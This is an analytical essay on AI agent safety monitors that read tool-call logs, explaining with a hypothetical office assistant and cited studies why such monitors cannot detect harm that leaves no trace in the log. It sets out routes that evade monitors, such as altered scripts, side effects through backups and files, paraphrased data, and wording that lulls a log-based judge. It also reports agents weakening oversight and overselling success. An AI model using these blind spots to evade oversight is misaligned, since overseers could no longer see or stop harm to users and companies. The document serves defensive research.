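# Why monitors of AI agents' action sequences miss harm that lies outside the log

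## What a sequence-level check reads and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through other software. At each turn, the model reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a tool call, which is a request to an outside program to do something such as read a file, run a command, or send an email. The program's result is added to the conversation, and the model takes its next turn. Because tool calls can affect real files and mailboxes, an agent that makes a mistake or follows an instruction planted by an attacker can do damage outside the conversation.

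Model developers train agents to refuse harmful requests, but that training is unreliable, so operators often add a monitor. A monitor is a separate program that reads the log of the agent's tool calls as it grows and can block the next one. The log lists the calls in order, with their arguments and returned results. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe a monitor by what part of the record it reads, when it makes a check, and how it turns what it has read into a suspicion score. In their notation whatever the monitor reads is a subset of the record. That looks like an innocuous line of set theory, and it is where the trouble starts. (Some monitors also read the user's messages or the model's written reasoning. Those are further records, and they don't change the basic situation.)

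### Why checking one call at a time fails

The simplest monitor checks each call by itself. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes a case where this fails without an attacker. An agent has 1,500 euros for a trip and, to save time, books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel. Each booking fits the budget, but together they exceed it by 100 euros. The agent cancels the hotel but cannot recover the 900 euros it spent on the non-refundable flight.

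*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a maintenance guide tells an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into a DNS record, an entry in the internet's directory of names. Reading a file and updating a DNS record are both routine. But the value is the server's credential, and whoever controls that domain can now read it. This is composed harm, which several steps produce together even though the rules allow each step on its own.

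The obvious remedy is a sequence-level check, also called a stateful monitor, which judges each step in light of the earlier ones. There is decent evidence that this helps. *SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested scientific research agents on a benchmark of high-risk tasks. In 80 tasks, an existing monitor approved every call, but GPT-4o, a language model acting as judge, rated the whole run unsafe. The paper's own verifier, which reads each proposed call together with the full call history, caught 63 of these (78.8%). In one biology task, the older monitor had approved three requests one by one, but the verifier stopped the third because the three together pointed towards dangerous work on a pathogen. The verifier did worst in information science, where it caught 9 of 14. Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues suspect that data leaks look different from the laboratory sequences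 they had tuned it for.

The judge, GPT-4o, is a weak point in that count. In an informal check on 60 tasks, its scores correlated with human labels at about 0.81 in biology and chemistry but only 0.62 in physics and materials science. The denominator matters more here, because GPT-4o rated each run from its trajectory, so a harm that left no sign in the trajectory could not have been among the 80. The 78.8% is therefore a catch rate only for harm visible in the sequence of calls.

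### One entry in the log

How much a sequence makes visible depends on what each entry contains. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, built a language for writing rules about sequences of tool calls, such as "a search must come before the final answer". Their format is typical and unusually explicit. They record step $i$ as

$$c_i = (n_i, a_i, r_i, i)$$

where $n_i$ is the name of the tool, $a_i$ the arguments, $r_i$ the result and $i$ the position in the sequence. If an agent's first act is to open a price list, the entry holds the name of the file-reading tool, the path of the file, the text that came back, and the number 0.

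The same format supports live blocking. Before a call runs, the AgentLTL software appends it to the earlier entries and tests the longer sequence. The software blocks the call if it would violate an enforceable rule in a way that no later step could fix. The proposed call has a name and arguments but no result, because it has not run. Earlier steps do have results, but the check only compares them with other values and does not infer from them what the calls did.

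The four fields give the order of calls but not their clock times. They don't identify the account, the session or any other agent working on the same files, and they don't describe the files before or after the call. If a command starts a second program, the entry holds the text of the command and whatever came back, but the second program's own actions get no entries. Elkoussy and Perez list timing, privacy and coordination between agents as outside their current scheme.

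None of this hurts them in their main benchmark, where blocking a violating call with a warning improved compliance with the rules for five of seven models. The benchmark's tools are eight arithmetic functions that take integers and return integers or lists of integers. Elkoussy and Perez chose them for a good reason, which was to be able to compute the correct answer exactly. But these functions always give the same output for the same input and have no effect beyond returning it.

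In an office, what happened and what got written down can differ, so it helps to have separate words for them. The history is everything relevant that happened, logged or not. The world state is the condition of files, databases, accounts, running programs and people at a given moment. A side effect is a change to the world state that a tool call causes but its log entry does not show.

A side effect can be as ordinary as a payment that goes through while its confirmation gets lost. In Trofimov and Novikov's model, the payment either happened or did not, and "unknown" describes only the state of the software that requested it. Even after a confirmed write, the agent has no record of the new state without a fresh read call, so *LedgerAgent* (2026), a method for agents that must follow company policy, requires one after every successful write. Side effects can also be deliberate, as in the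 cases used in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where a tampered tool does the job the user asked for and a hidden second one as well.

Each log entry could include more information. *Contract2Tool* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026) records the state before the call, the tool, the arguments, the execution status, the output and the state after the call. This is feasible because its tools are mock-ups in a synthetic benchmark, where "state" means a set of variables from a vocabulary fixed in advance. Nobody can log the condition of an entire company before and after every call.

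### The office assistant

Suppose a company's staff use an office assistant, an agent that can read and write files, run commands and send email for them. The company's one policy for the agent is that customer records must not leave the company. In general, a policy is the rule that separates harmful histories from harmless ones.

The company keeps its customer records in one folder. When a call reads a file in that folder, the monitor sets a flag that stays up until the session ends. A session is one continuous run of the agent, after which the agent's context is cleared, and usually the monitor's memory is too. While the flag is up, the monitor blocks every email to an address outside the company and allows all other calls.

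Here are two sessions as the monitor reads them.

| Session | Position | Tool | Arguments | Result | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | read file | customer folder, renewals list | 40 rows | allows, sets flag |
| A | 1 | write file | drafts folder, a short summary | done | allows |
| A | 2 | send email | outside consultant; names the three largest customers and what they pay | none yet | blocks |
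| B | 0 | read file | sales folder, price list | prices | allows |
| B | 1 | send email | outside buyer; quotes the prices | sent | allows, flag is down |
| B | 2 | read file | customer folder, renewals list | 40 rows | allows, sets flag |
| B | 3 | send email | colleague in accounts; includes the 40 rows | sent | allows, address is inside |

The monitor correctly intervenes in session A. The email alone could pass for ordinary business correspondence, and only the read at position 0 shows that it contains customer data. The monitor is also right not to intervene in session B, because the outside email was sent before the customer records were read and the later email was internal. A check that judged each call separately, by its type and address, could not tell the two sessions apart. It would have to block all outside email or block access to the customer folder, and either ban would make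 the assistant much less useful.

The rule sometimes blocks harmless actions even when the log contains enough information to recognize them as harmless. If the assistant reads the renewals list and then emails a caterer about Thursday's lunch, the monitor blocks the email. A more sophisticated monitor could avoid this mistake by reading the email's text, which is logged in the arguments. The harder cases are those in which the log doesn't contain the information a monitor would need.

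### Sound, transparent, complete

A monitor is sound if it lets no harmful sequence through, and transparent if it never blocks a harmless one. The terms come from research on runtime enforcement, which studies programs that supervise other programs as they run. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) gives soundness and transparency as the minimum guarantees a monitor should offer. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a monitor that blocks everything is sound and one that blocks nothing is transparent. A check is complete for a given policy if it is both. The office monitor is not transparent, as the lunch order shows. Whether it is sound depends on whether "harmful" refers to the log or to the history. Here it refers to the history, because the harm to customers occurs there.

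Even a complete log does not let a monitor enforce every policy. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider proved that a monitor whose only power is to stop a program can enforce only safety properties, which are policies whose every violation happens at a definite step and cannot be undone by later steps. Such a monitor cannot see future steps, so the steps so far must be enough to establish a violation.

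"Every complaint eventually gets a reply" fails this test because a reply could always come at the next step, so Elkoussy and Perez check rules of that form only after the run is over. The office policy passes if the forbidden event is a copy of the records, or of their contents, reaching an outsider, because no later step can take the email back once the consultant has it. A stricter reading would require that outsiders can infer nothing about the records from anything the company's systems do. Schneider points out that such policies depend on what the system would have done in other possible runs, so no monitor of a single run can enforce them exactly. In practice, monitors enforce a stronger policy, even though it also blocks the lunch orders.

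The office policy, on the sensible reading, is therefore of the right type. A complete check requires this, but it also has other conditions, one of which appears in Schneider's paper. The paper's first example, the direct ancestor of the office monitor, is a two-state machine that forbids sending a message after reading a file. The machine captures the intended rule only if every way of sending is recorded as a "send" and every way of reading as a "read". Schneider warns that there may be many ways to send, some obvious and "others buried deep within the bowels of the target". He was writing about ordinary programs, and an assistant that can run arbitrary commands has far more ways to send than they do.

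*Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) makes the same point about agents. It treats a run as a log of events, in a vocabulary that the checking system's designer chooses. Suppose the vocabulary covers reading and sending email, and the rule says that the agent must answer each message unless it came from a no-reply address. An agent that reads a message, leaks a password and then sends its answer has obeyed the rule, because the vocabulary has no event for the leak.

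They also show that the choice of recording method can flip a verdict. When an agent hands a resource to a helper, one reasonable recorder notes the release before the helper starts and another notes it after the helper finishes. The same run then gives two logs, and one of them breaks the rule while the other does not. The recording method therefore has to be part of the setup, and with that method fixed each history produces exactly one log:

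$$\text{log} = f(\text{history})$$

The monitor's decisions are a function of the log, which is a function of the history. In the office example, $f$ keeps tool names, arguments, returned results and their order, and drops the rest. Each of the following sections starts from the same assistant and policy and changes one thing about how the harm comes about.

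## Two histories with the same log: the central argument

At the end of each month, the office assistant runs a reporting script that a colleague keeps in a shared folder. The log gains one entry, which holds the command, the script's name and the result "report finished". In one history, the script only adds up the month's sales. In another, somebody has altered it so that it also sends the customer list to an address outside the company. The log entry is the same in both histories. No logged call touched the customer folder, so the monitor's flag is down and the monitor allows the call both times.

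These histories are indistinguishable, meaning they leave the same log although one is harmful and the other is not. If $h_1$ is the harmful history and $h_0$ the harmless one, then $f(h_1) = f(h_0)$. The company could tighten the monitor until it blocks the script, but would then lose an honest sales report every month.

### The argument step by step

The argument has two premises. The first is that the monitor's verdict depends only on the log and on the monitor's own random choices. Many monitors are language models, which can give different answers to the same text. Pramod and colleagues therefore averaged five sampled scores for the models they ran themselves. But this randomness carries no information about what the script did.

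*VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor that passes the sequence of tool calls to a logic solver, which decides exactly whether the sequence obeys every rule the operator wrote. But the verdict covers only the recorded calls. The paper acknowledges that the monitor cannot detect anything that happens without a separate tool call, such as what a script does once it is running.

The other premise is that a harmful history and a harmless one can leave the same log. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) treats this as a structural limit on monitoring tool calls. If a protected effect can happen by an unrecorded route, the recorded calls "cannot distinguish a safe execution from an undetected bypass".

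Let $b$ be the probability that the monitor blocks something when it reads the shared log. Since both histories produce that log, $b$ is the same for both. A sound monitor must stop the harmful history, which requires $b = 1$, and a transparent monitor must leave the harmless one alone, which requires $b = 0$. No monitor can do both, so no complete check exists for this policy and this log. A monitor that blocks at random with $b = 0.5$ stops half the leaks and half the honest reports.

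Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling*, prove this as a lemma about any observation of any system, including the randomised case. They needed it for groups of cooperating agents, to show that the bare pattern of which event led to which cannot establish whether the work was properly justified. (They call a monitor "complete" when it approves every acceptable case, which is what "transparent" means here.)

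A monitor can change the later log by blocking a call, so the two logs can differ, but only after the first block. The logs are still identical when the monitor decides on that block.

The proof does not depend on how good the monitor is. A longer memory lets the monitor keep more of the log, and a more capable model lets it interpret the log better, but the log is the same in both histories.

### When the logs are similar but not identical

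Most pairs of real logs differ somewhere, so a statistical version of the argument is more useful. Call each run that the monitor judges an episode. Let $P_1$ be the probability distribution of logs from harmful episodes and $P_0$ the distribution of logs from harmless ones. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of logs $A$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_1, P_0) = \max_A \,\lvert P_1(A) - P_0(A) \rvert$$

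It is 0 when the two distributions are the same and 1 when some set contains every log of one kind and none of the other.

Take $A$ to be the set of logs on which the monitor raises an alarm. Its detection rate $D$, the share of harmful episodes that it flags, is then $P_1(A)$. Its false-alarm rate $F$, the share of harmless episodes that it flags, is $P_0(A)$. So

$$D - F = P_1(A) - P_0(A) \le \mathrm{TV}(P_1, P_0)$$

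because the difference for one particular set cannot exceed the largest difference for any set. If the monitor raises an alarm on log $\ell$ only with some probability $m(\ell)$, the gap becomes

$$D - F = \sum_\ell m(\ell)\,\bigl[P_1(\ell) - P_0(\ell)\bigr]$$

This sum is largest when $m(\ell)$ is 1 wherever the bracket is positive and 0 elsewhere. A monitor with these values is deterministic, so the bound already covers it.

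In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) use the bound to explain why some automatic checks miss failures. They note that it covers everything the monitor receives, including any records of past normal runs. In the extreme case, the distributions are identical, so the distance is 0 and every monitor flags harmful and harmless episodes at the same rate.

In principle, a monitor can also reach the bound by raising an alarm on exactly those logs that are more likely under harm than under harmless use. Building that monitor would require knowing both distributions, and a company that has seen only three leaks doesn't know $P_1$, the distribution of logs under harm.

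### What a small gap means when harm is rare

Suppose harmful episodes leave an odd-looking log 20% of the time, harmless episodes do so 10% of the time, and the logs differ in no other way. The distance between the two distributions of logs is then 0.10, so no monitor's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than ten percentage points.

Suppose 1,000 of a million episodes are harmful. A monitor that flags every odd log catches 200 of them, but it also flags 10% of the 999,000 harmless episodes. That makes 99,900 false alarms, or about 500 for each harmful episode caught. The other 800 harmful episodes have ordinary logs. To catch 900 of the 1,000, the monitor would have to flag every odd log and seven in eight ordinary ones, which would raise about 887,000 false alarms.

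Much of the difficulty comes from how rare harm is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this point about systems that look for break-ins on computer networks, arguing that the false-alarm rate is what limits their performance.

Operators of agents work with very few alarms. SecurityBrief reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of its internal coding agents' runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation reached the highest level. That is at most about one alert in 10,000 runs. At that rate, a monitor in the worked example could raise 100 alarms per million episodes. If it raised them all on odd logs, it would catch on average one harmful episode per five million episodes. Harm may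 be far easier to distinguish from normal work in OpenAI's logs than in the example's invented ones. OpenAI also says its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, which is encouraging, but an employee who sees little more than the transcript would also miss the altered script.

Harm can be more common than in this example. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an analysis of 8,600 real transcripts, found that coding agents seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of the sessions from a public dataset, and seriously oversold their success in 1.8%. If 2% of episodes were harmful, the monitor in the example would catch 4,000 harmful episodes and raise 98,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 25 would be real instead of one in 500. The gap between its detection rate and its false-alarm rate would still be 0.10. The paper's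 percentages include only misbehaviour that judges could find in transcripts.

### What the objections save

**The monitor could also check things outside the log.** Before it allows the month-end call, it could open the script, and in this example that would be enough to distinguish the two histories. But whatever the monitor finds becomes part of its log, and the same argument applies to the enlarged log. Other pairs of histories may still match there, for instance if the script starts a second program that the monitor did not open.

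Checks that compare independent sources can catch many failures that other checks miss. Cao and colleagues had coding agents write programs that ran without a model monitoring them, along with checks meant to report failures. In one test domain, the program compiled a daily report but had no way to observe whether the report was correct. Checks written under the standard instructions missed 95% of failures after the environment changed. The researchers then told Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that it would be called back for repairs only if a check failed. Its new checks compared the answers to independent requests to the same service and missed none of the failures. The three open models given the same explanation still missed between 84% and 100%. These failures came from changes in a simulated environment, and nobody was trying to make the independent answers agree.

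Two theoretical results show how far this reply holds. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that the information available to a rule limits how well it can trade off misses against false blocks, and that richer information can only improve that limit. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves, for agents that run in long loops, that when harmful and harmless cases produce identical observations, a monitor's detection rate must equal its false-alarm rate, but outside evidence that separates the cases can make detection perfect.

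This objection preserves much of the case for monitoring, and most of the practical remedies come from it. But the monitor uses the log to decide whether to open the script, and the log is the same in the harmless history. To open the altered script, it must therefore also open the unaltered one every month.

Two long logs will hardly ever match exactly, because logs are full of file names, wording and returned text. A single matching pair is enough to rule out a complete check, but if such a pair occurs once in a century, the company can accept an incomplete one. This is a fair objection to the strict argument on its own.

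It is less effective against the statistical version, because logs can differ in ways unrelated to harm. Stamping every log with a fresh random number would make each log unique but would not change the distance between the harmful and harmless distributions.

Whether differences between real logs track harm is an empirical question, which the bound can partly answer. Apart from sampling error, the distance is at least as large as any monitor's measured gap. On attacks in which text from a tool contains planted instructions, one monitor tested by Pramod and colleagues caught 99.7% of harmful runs with at most 10% false alarms, so the distance in that benchmark is at least about 0.90. The logs there are nearly enough to identify the harmful runs. But a language model wrote the agent's turns and simulated every tool result, so nothing happened outside the transcript, and the benchmark can't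 contain an altered script whose second job leaves no trace. A small gap doesn't show that the distance is small, since the monitor may just be poor.

**Prior suspicion may help.** The operator may already have reason to think that something is wrong. Bayes' rule says what a log can add to that:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{harm} \mid \ell)}{\Pr(\text{no harm} \mid \ell)} = \frac{\Pr(\text{harm})}{\Pr(\text{no harm})} \times \frac{P_1(\ell)}{P_0(\ell)}$$

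If the log is equally likely under harm and no harm, the last fraction is 1 and the operator remains as suspicious as before. General suspicion can still justify a decision. For example, after hearing that somebody has tampered with the shared folder, the company might sensibly stop all scripts for a week, including the honest ones.

Suspicion helps more when it applies only to some episodes. Suppose that all 1,000 harmful episodes in the worked example come from a group of 10,000 that the operator has reason to distrust. Flagging only the odd logs in that group still catches 200 harmful episodes, and false alarms drop from 99,900 to 900. Flagging the whole group catches all 1,000 but raises 9,000 false alarms. The improvement comes from new information about whether each episode belongs to the group. Adding it to the monitor's inputs raises the distance between those inputs in harmful and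 harmless episodes from 0.10 to about 0.99. If the operator's distrust is unrelated to where the harm is, the distance stays at 0.10.

### Forgotten, missing and unrecognised information

When a monitor misses a harm, more memory or a better model is the fix people tend to suggest, and sometimes it works. If the assistant reads the renewals list on Monday and emails its contents to an outsider on Tuesday, a monitor that cleared its flag overnight no longer has the information it needs, and keeping the flag up would fix that. If the customer rows and the email are both in today's log, but the monitor classifies the email as small talk because the assistant has paraphrased the rows, a better model or rule could catch it.

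With the altered script, the monitor never received the information, so neither remedy helps. A rough test is whether an expert with the full log, unlimited time and no other source could tell the harmful history from the harmless one. If so, the monitor failed to retain or recognise something. If not, the information is missing from the log, which is the only failure discussed here.

Most published measurements concern recognition, so the distinction matters when interpreting them. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, reported as an early result that language-model monitors judged the intent behind tasks split into smaller steps with up to 86% accuracy. They did much worse when unrelated harmless steps were mixed in.

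Newer monitors score higher but still have trouble using the information they are given. Pramod and colleagues gave two monitors the same full transcripts of runs with planted instructions. They asked one about the intent of the tasks taken together and the other about the agent's current action. The score is the probability that a monitor ranks a random harmful run above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. The monitor asked about intent scored 0.52, and the one asked about the action scored 0.99. Both had the same text, so the difference came entirely from how they interpreted it.

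On harmful tasks that a user had split into innocent-looking requests, most monitors again ranked the runs well, with scores of 0.90 to 0.96 for a selection of the main designs, but their timing was worse. The researchers checked whether the first flag fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the step that completed the goal. For monitors that judged the agent's actions, this happened in only 33% to 50% of harmful runs. Nearly all the other first flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. An operator who acts on such a flag prevents the harm, but stopping runs at these steps would also stop some innocent work.

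The checks that Cao and colleagues studied failed for a more mundane reason, which is that they didn't use evidence already in the records. In one case, a program played a submarine game in which it had to rescue divers, and a check tested whether reaching a diver added one to the number on board. When the researchers changed the game so that divers swam away, the submarine never reached another one, so the check had nothing to test and rescues fell to zero without an alarm. Such checks missed 52% of the game's failures. Adding 32 randomly chosen statistics from the same records cut that to 4%.

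*Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) found that the internal activity of three guard models, which are language models trained to label content as safe or unsafe, contained a safety distinction that their verdicts did not reflect. The paper tested the guards on pairs of agent runs with identical messages and final actions. In one run of each pair, the description of the called tool was missing information, which changed whether the call counted as safe. All three guards' outputs were no better than chance at identifying the unsafe run, but a simple readout of their internal activity identified it in up to 94% of pairs. When the researchers made the same edit to a tool that the agent never used, the readout fell to near chance, as it should.

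Those pairs also show that the boundary depends on what the log records. The four-field format of tool name, arguments, result and position omits the tool's description, so both runs of a pair would leave the same log, and a guard with perfect judgment would do no better than the three that failed.

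## Effects that travel through files, databases and other programs

A sales manager asks the office assistant for a quarterly review. The assistant reads the renewals list in the customer folder, copies its 40 rows into an appendix, and saves the report in the shared reports folder. Reading the list sets a flag in the monitor, but the flag blocks only email to outside addresses, so the monitor allows the assistant to save the report. That night, a backup program that the company has run for years copies the reports folder to an outside storage firm, and the customer records leave the company without any email.

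The log accurately records a read and a write. It would contain the same two entries if the backup program copied the folder to a server in the company's basement, and then nothing would have leaked. The month-end script did harm because somebody had altered it, but here nobody has altered anything, and the backup program runs as it did the night before.

Blocking every write while the flag is set would stop this leak, but it would also block most work with customer records, since most of that work ends with writing a file.

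### What a tool call leaves open

The effect of a tool call depends on the software that carries it out and on the state of the world at that moment, and the log entry contains neither.

Some checks use only the request. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a firewall that compares a call's arguments with 22 patterns typical of attacks before the call runs. It blocked all 48 attacks in a suite its developers had compiled and wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls. This works when the harm is visible in the arguments, but a request to save a report in the reports folder matches no attack pattern, no matter where the backup program later sends the folder.

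The command that runs may differ from the one in the log. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, examined 47,828 commands that coding agents had issued during ordinary work at a company. A command passes through five layers of software before it reaches the program that acts on it, and any of them can change it. To see what arrived, the researchers replaced the receiving program with one that only reported its input. On the company's Windows machines, the command tool of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had changed 12.0% of the commands that contained code, escape sequences or long text. When the change affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error 80.7% of the time. The changes were accidental, and Yang and colleagues measured wasted work, not harm. But a monitor reading those logs would have approved a different command from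 the one the computer ran.

The same command can do different things in different places. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command that clears out old build files and recompiles a program. A settings file in the project determines what the command deletes, so it removes temporary files in one project but the source code and its whole history in another.

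One test used 102 pairs of tasks. In each pair, a user makes an ordinary request that involves running a tool supplied with the project. The request and the command are the same in both tasks, but one version of the tool also deletes or overwrites a file that it should leave alone, while the other is harmless. One guard model, which reads the request and the earlier steps, blocked the command in 8.8% of the harmful tasks and 8.8% of the harmless ones. This matches the prediction that a monitor can't distinguish harmful from harmless tasks when their logs are identical.

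Giving a monitor more text to read did not solve this. With the command alone, the researchers' own approver, also a language model, let 44.1% of the dangerous tasks end in harm and blocked 52.0% of the twins. With the full dialogue, harm fell to 17.6%, but the approver now blocked 61.8% of the twins. (Agents sometimes read a tool's source code before running it, so the dialogues in a pair could differ.)

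Writes have a similar problem because other programs act on the data written. A new row in an orders database may cause an invoicing program to bill a customer, while the agent's log shows only the new row. The office backup is another example, and it also shows how copying breaks the link between data and its source. The monitor recognises customer records by their folder, so once the rows are in the report, reading them looks like reading any other report. Labels that follow the data would preserve the link, but they tend to spread and block harmless work too.

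### A judge that reads the world

Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, measured how much harm a judge misses when it has only the log. They used the same language model and the same list of harms for both judges, and varied only what the model could read. The log judge received the user's task, the record of the agent's steps and the agent's closing message. The world judge saw neither the steps nor the message, but had read-only tools for inspecting the files, screens or web pages the agent had worked on. Both judges ruled after the run ended.

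The runs came from three environments. Two belong to DecodingTrust, a platform for attacking agents inside sealed-off test systems. In one, agents could run commands and edit files, and the harms included stolen files, recorded keystrokes and destructive edits. In the other, agents used a web browser, and the harms included stolen passwords and card details and damage to the user's saved profile. Setia and colleagues separately inspected the final state to establish what had happened in these two environments. The third, OS-Harm, consists of 150 recorded runs of agents using a desktop computer. People had labelled these runs as safe or unsafe, and they cover deliberate misuse, instructions planted by outsiders and agents' own mistakes.

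Both judges gave a verdict on 127 harmful runs.

| Environment | Harmful runs | Caught by both | World judge only | Log judge only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands and files | 44 | 28 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Browser | 22 | 5 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Desktop (OS-Harm) | 61 | 33 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 127 | 66 | 33 | 10 | 18 |

On average, the log judge caught 60% of the harms and the world judge caught 78%. Together they caught 86%, counting a run as harmful if either judge flagged it. Results varied widely between environments. In the browser, the world judge caught 95% and the log judge 23%, partly because a click, unlike a typed command, doesn't show what it is meant to do. On OS-Harm, the log judge was slightly ahead, with 67% against 64%.

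Many of the 33 harms that only the world judge caught had innocent-looking logs. In some cases, the agent had put the material in an unexpected place. In one browser run, the agent replaced the user's saved payment card with another, but the log recorded only that it had written a card.

The 33 probably include some harms that a better reader could have found in the log. In the DecodingTrust environments, the log judge missed 31 harms, and for 27 of them its stated reasons included that the action was authorised, requested or routine. Setia and colleagues tested whether such language affects the judge by having an agent run the same harmful copying commands under differently worded instructions. When the instructions asked for a short confirmation that the job was done, the log judge caught the harm in 4 of 6 runs. When they also declared everything fully authorised, it caught 1 of 6. The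 drop could be chance with so few runs. But the command was in the log every time, so when the log judge missed the harm, it had failed to recognise it. The world judge, which never saw the wording, caught the harm in all 30 runs of this test.

The world judge missed ten harms that the log judge caught. In eight of them, the harm was that the agent followed an instruction, and it left the world unchanged. Someone who inspects only the result can't see an attempt or an intention. One of the other two is probably a labelling error, since the network setting counted as harm seems to have been there before the agent started.

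Two of the 18 harms that neither judge caught show what a single inspection can miss. In one, a run that involved recording a user's keystrokes, the effect had not yet appeared when the world judge made its inspection. In the other, the agent deleted documents, but the world judge had no earlier copy of the folder, so it could not tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. The log contained the delete command, but the log judge did not report harm.

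On OS-Harm, adding the world judge to the log judge raised the detection rate from 67% to 77%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from 7% to 17%. Of the 86 harmless runs, the log judge wrongly flagged 6, the world judge 14, and the two together 15. The gap between the detection and false-alarm rates stayed at about 60 percentage points, so by that measure the world judge added nothing. This measure may understate its value, because people had labelled the runs from the record of the agent's steps, and flagging a harm visible only in the world would have counted as a false alarm. In the browser, neither judge raised a false alarm, but the world judge gave no verdict on 26 of the 75 runs.

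A single judge with both sources caught fewer of the harms than two separate judges did together: 91% against 93% in the command environment, 91% against 95% in the browser, and 69% against 77% on OS-Harm. The first two differences amount to only one or two runs, and Setia and colleagues draw no conclusion from them. They treat the way the combined judge worked as more important. On the same OS-Harm recordings, with the same tools and budget, the world judge made an average of 18.5 calls to gather evidence, while the combined judge, which also had an account of what had happened, made 7.4. Having both sources did help in some cases, and the combined judge caught both the keystroke case and the deleted documents.

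Inspecting the world is also slow. With an inexpensive model, the world judge took about two and a half minutes and cost 3.6 cents per OS-Harm run, roughly 1.7 times as much as the combined judge. With GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, it cost 51 cents. Running it continuously would be expensive and its verdicts vary between runs, so Setia and colleagues do not propose it as a live monitor. They would run it once over a large set of test tasks and turn each newly found route to harm into a fixed check, which is cheap and always gives the same answer. In the command environment, the existing fixed checks fired on only 8 of the 44 harms. They missed the others mostly because the researchers had deliberately changed the destination, file name or encoding that a check looked for.

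In the office example, a world judge would find customer rows in the reports folder the next morning. To discover that the data had left the company, it would also have to read the backup program's settings or inspect the storage firm's servers. Either check would come too late to stop the leak.

### Listing a tool's effects before anyone uses it

If operators knew in advance everything a tool could do, they would have less to discover afterwards through monitoring. At present they learn this mainly from the tool's written description, which can be wrong even when nobody is dishonest. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) notes that mismatches between description and code can come from outdated documentation.

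In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) propose getting the list from the code. Their example is a tool described as writing text to a file. It does so, but it also sends its own name and the length of the text to an outside statistics service. If a company is editing secret source code, even that may disclose too much.

The method starts with a program that analyzes the tool's source code without running it. The program follows every path the code could take and lists the kinds of effect it finds, such as reading files, writing files or using the network. This list is reliable, but it usually can't specify which files a tool writes, because the file path is supplied only when the tool is called. If some folders were off limits, a monitor with only this list would have to reject every tool that writes files.

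The tool's developer therefore puts a small sandbox around each effect. The sandbox is a layer of software that intercepts an action and checks it against the rules for that particular call before letting it through. By the time the tool tries to write, the sandbox has the actual path to check. Since a developer might forget a sandbox or connect it wrongly, the analysis program reads the code again to verify that no effect bypasses the sandboxes and that nothing in the tool can alter the rules. On the user's side, another program compares the list with the company's policy before each call and either refuses the call or sends it with the rules attached.

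Adam and colleagues tried a prototype on three situations, each in an acceptable and an unacceptable version. In one, a developer asks an agent to copy a settings file into a project and later to publish the project. This is fine if the file holds only ordinary settings, but if it holds a secret access key, publishing leaks the key. A conventional sandbox with fixed rules around the whole tool server handled three of the six versions correctly, no more than with no protection at all. Code analysis alone handled five, and analysis with sandboxes handled all six. The researchers replayed recorded sessions and supplied the right policy themselves, so the test shows that the method can work but doesn't measure its error rate.

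For now, the prototype analyses only tools written in Rust, a programming language whose strict rules make such analysis easier. Many tools are written in Python or JavaScript, where the analysis would have to reject more legitimate calls. The prototype also cannot yet follow an effect into a shell command, a database or a web service. Developers have to rewrite their tools, and a remote tool server has to prove that it is running the analysed code.

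Tools that are acceptable on their own can also be dangerous together. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) analysed 90,200 tools on 10,121 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents. Its researchers checked 150 of the reported problems by hand and confirmed 124 in a sandbox. They concluded that analysis has to cover chains of tools as well as single tools.

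Code analysis misses the office backup simply because the backup isn't one of the assistant's tools. Even a perfect analysis of the file-writing tool would show only that it writes files, because that is all the tool does. The sandbox could enforce a rule against putting customer data in the reports folder, but someone at the company would have to remember the backup and add the rule.

### Recording at the level of the operating system

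Programs depend on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, start other programs and make network connections. A recorder in the kernel can therefore record these actions even when they happen inside a script or program whose steps are not in the agent's log.

Such a record shows that a program opened a file, but not why. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tried to supply the reason by also capturing the agent's messages to and from its language model. The software links a message to an action by checking whether the agent's own program started the program that acted, whether the action followed within about half a second, and whether file names or addresses in the two records match. It added an average of 2.9% to the running time of three programming jobs. In a trial attack, planted instructions led the agent to send out a system file. The software recorded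 the whole chain, and a second language model identified that the actions did not fit the task.

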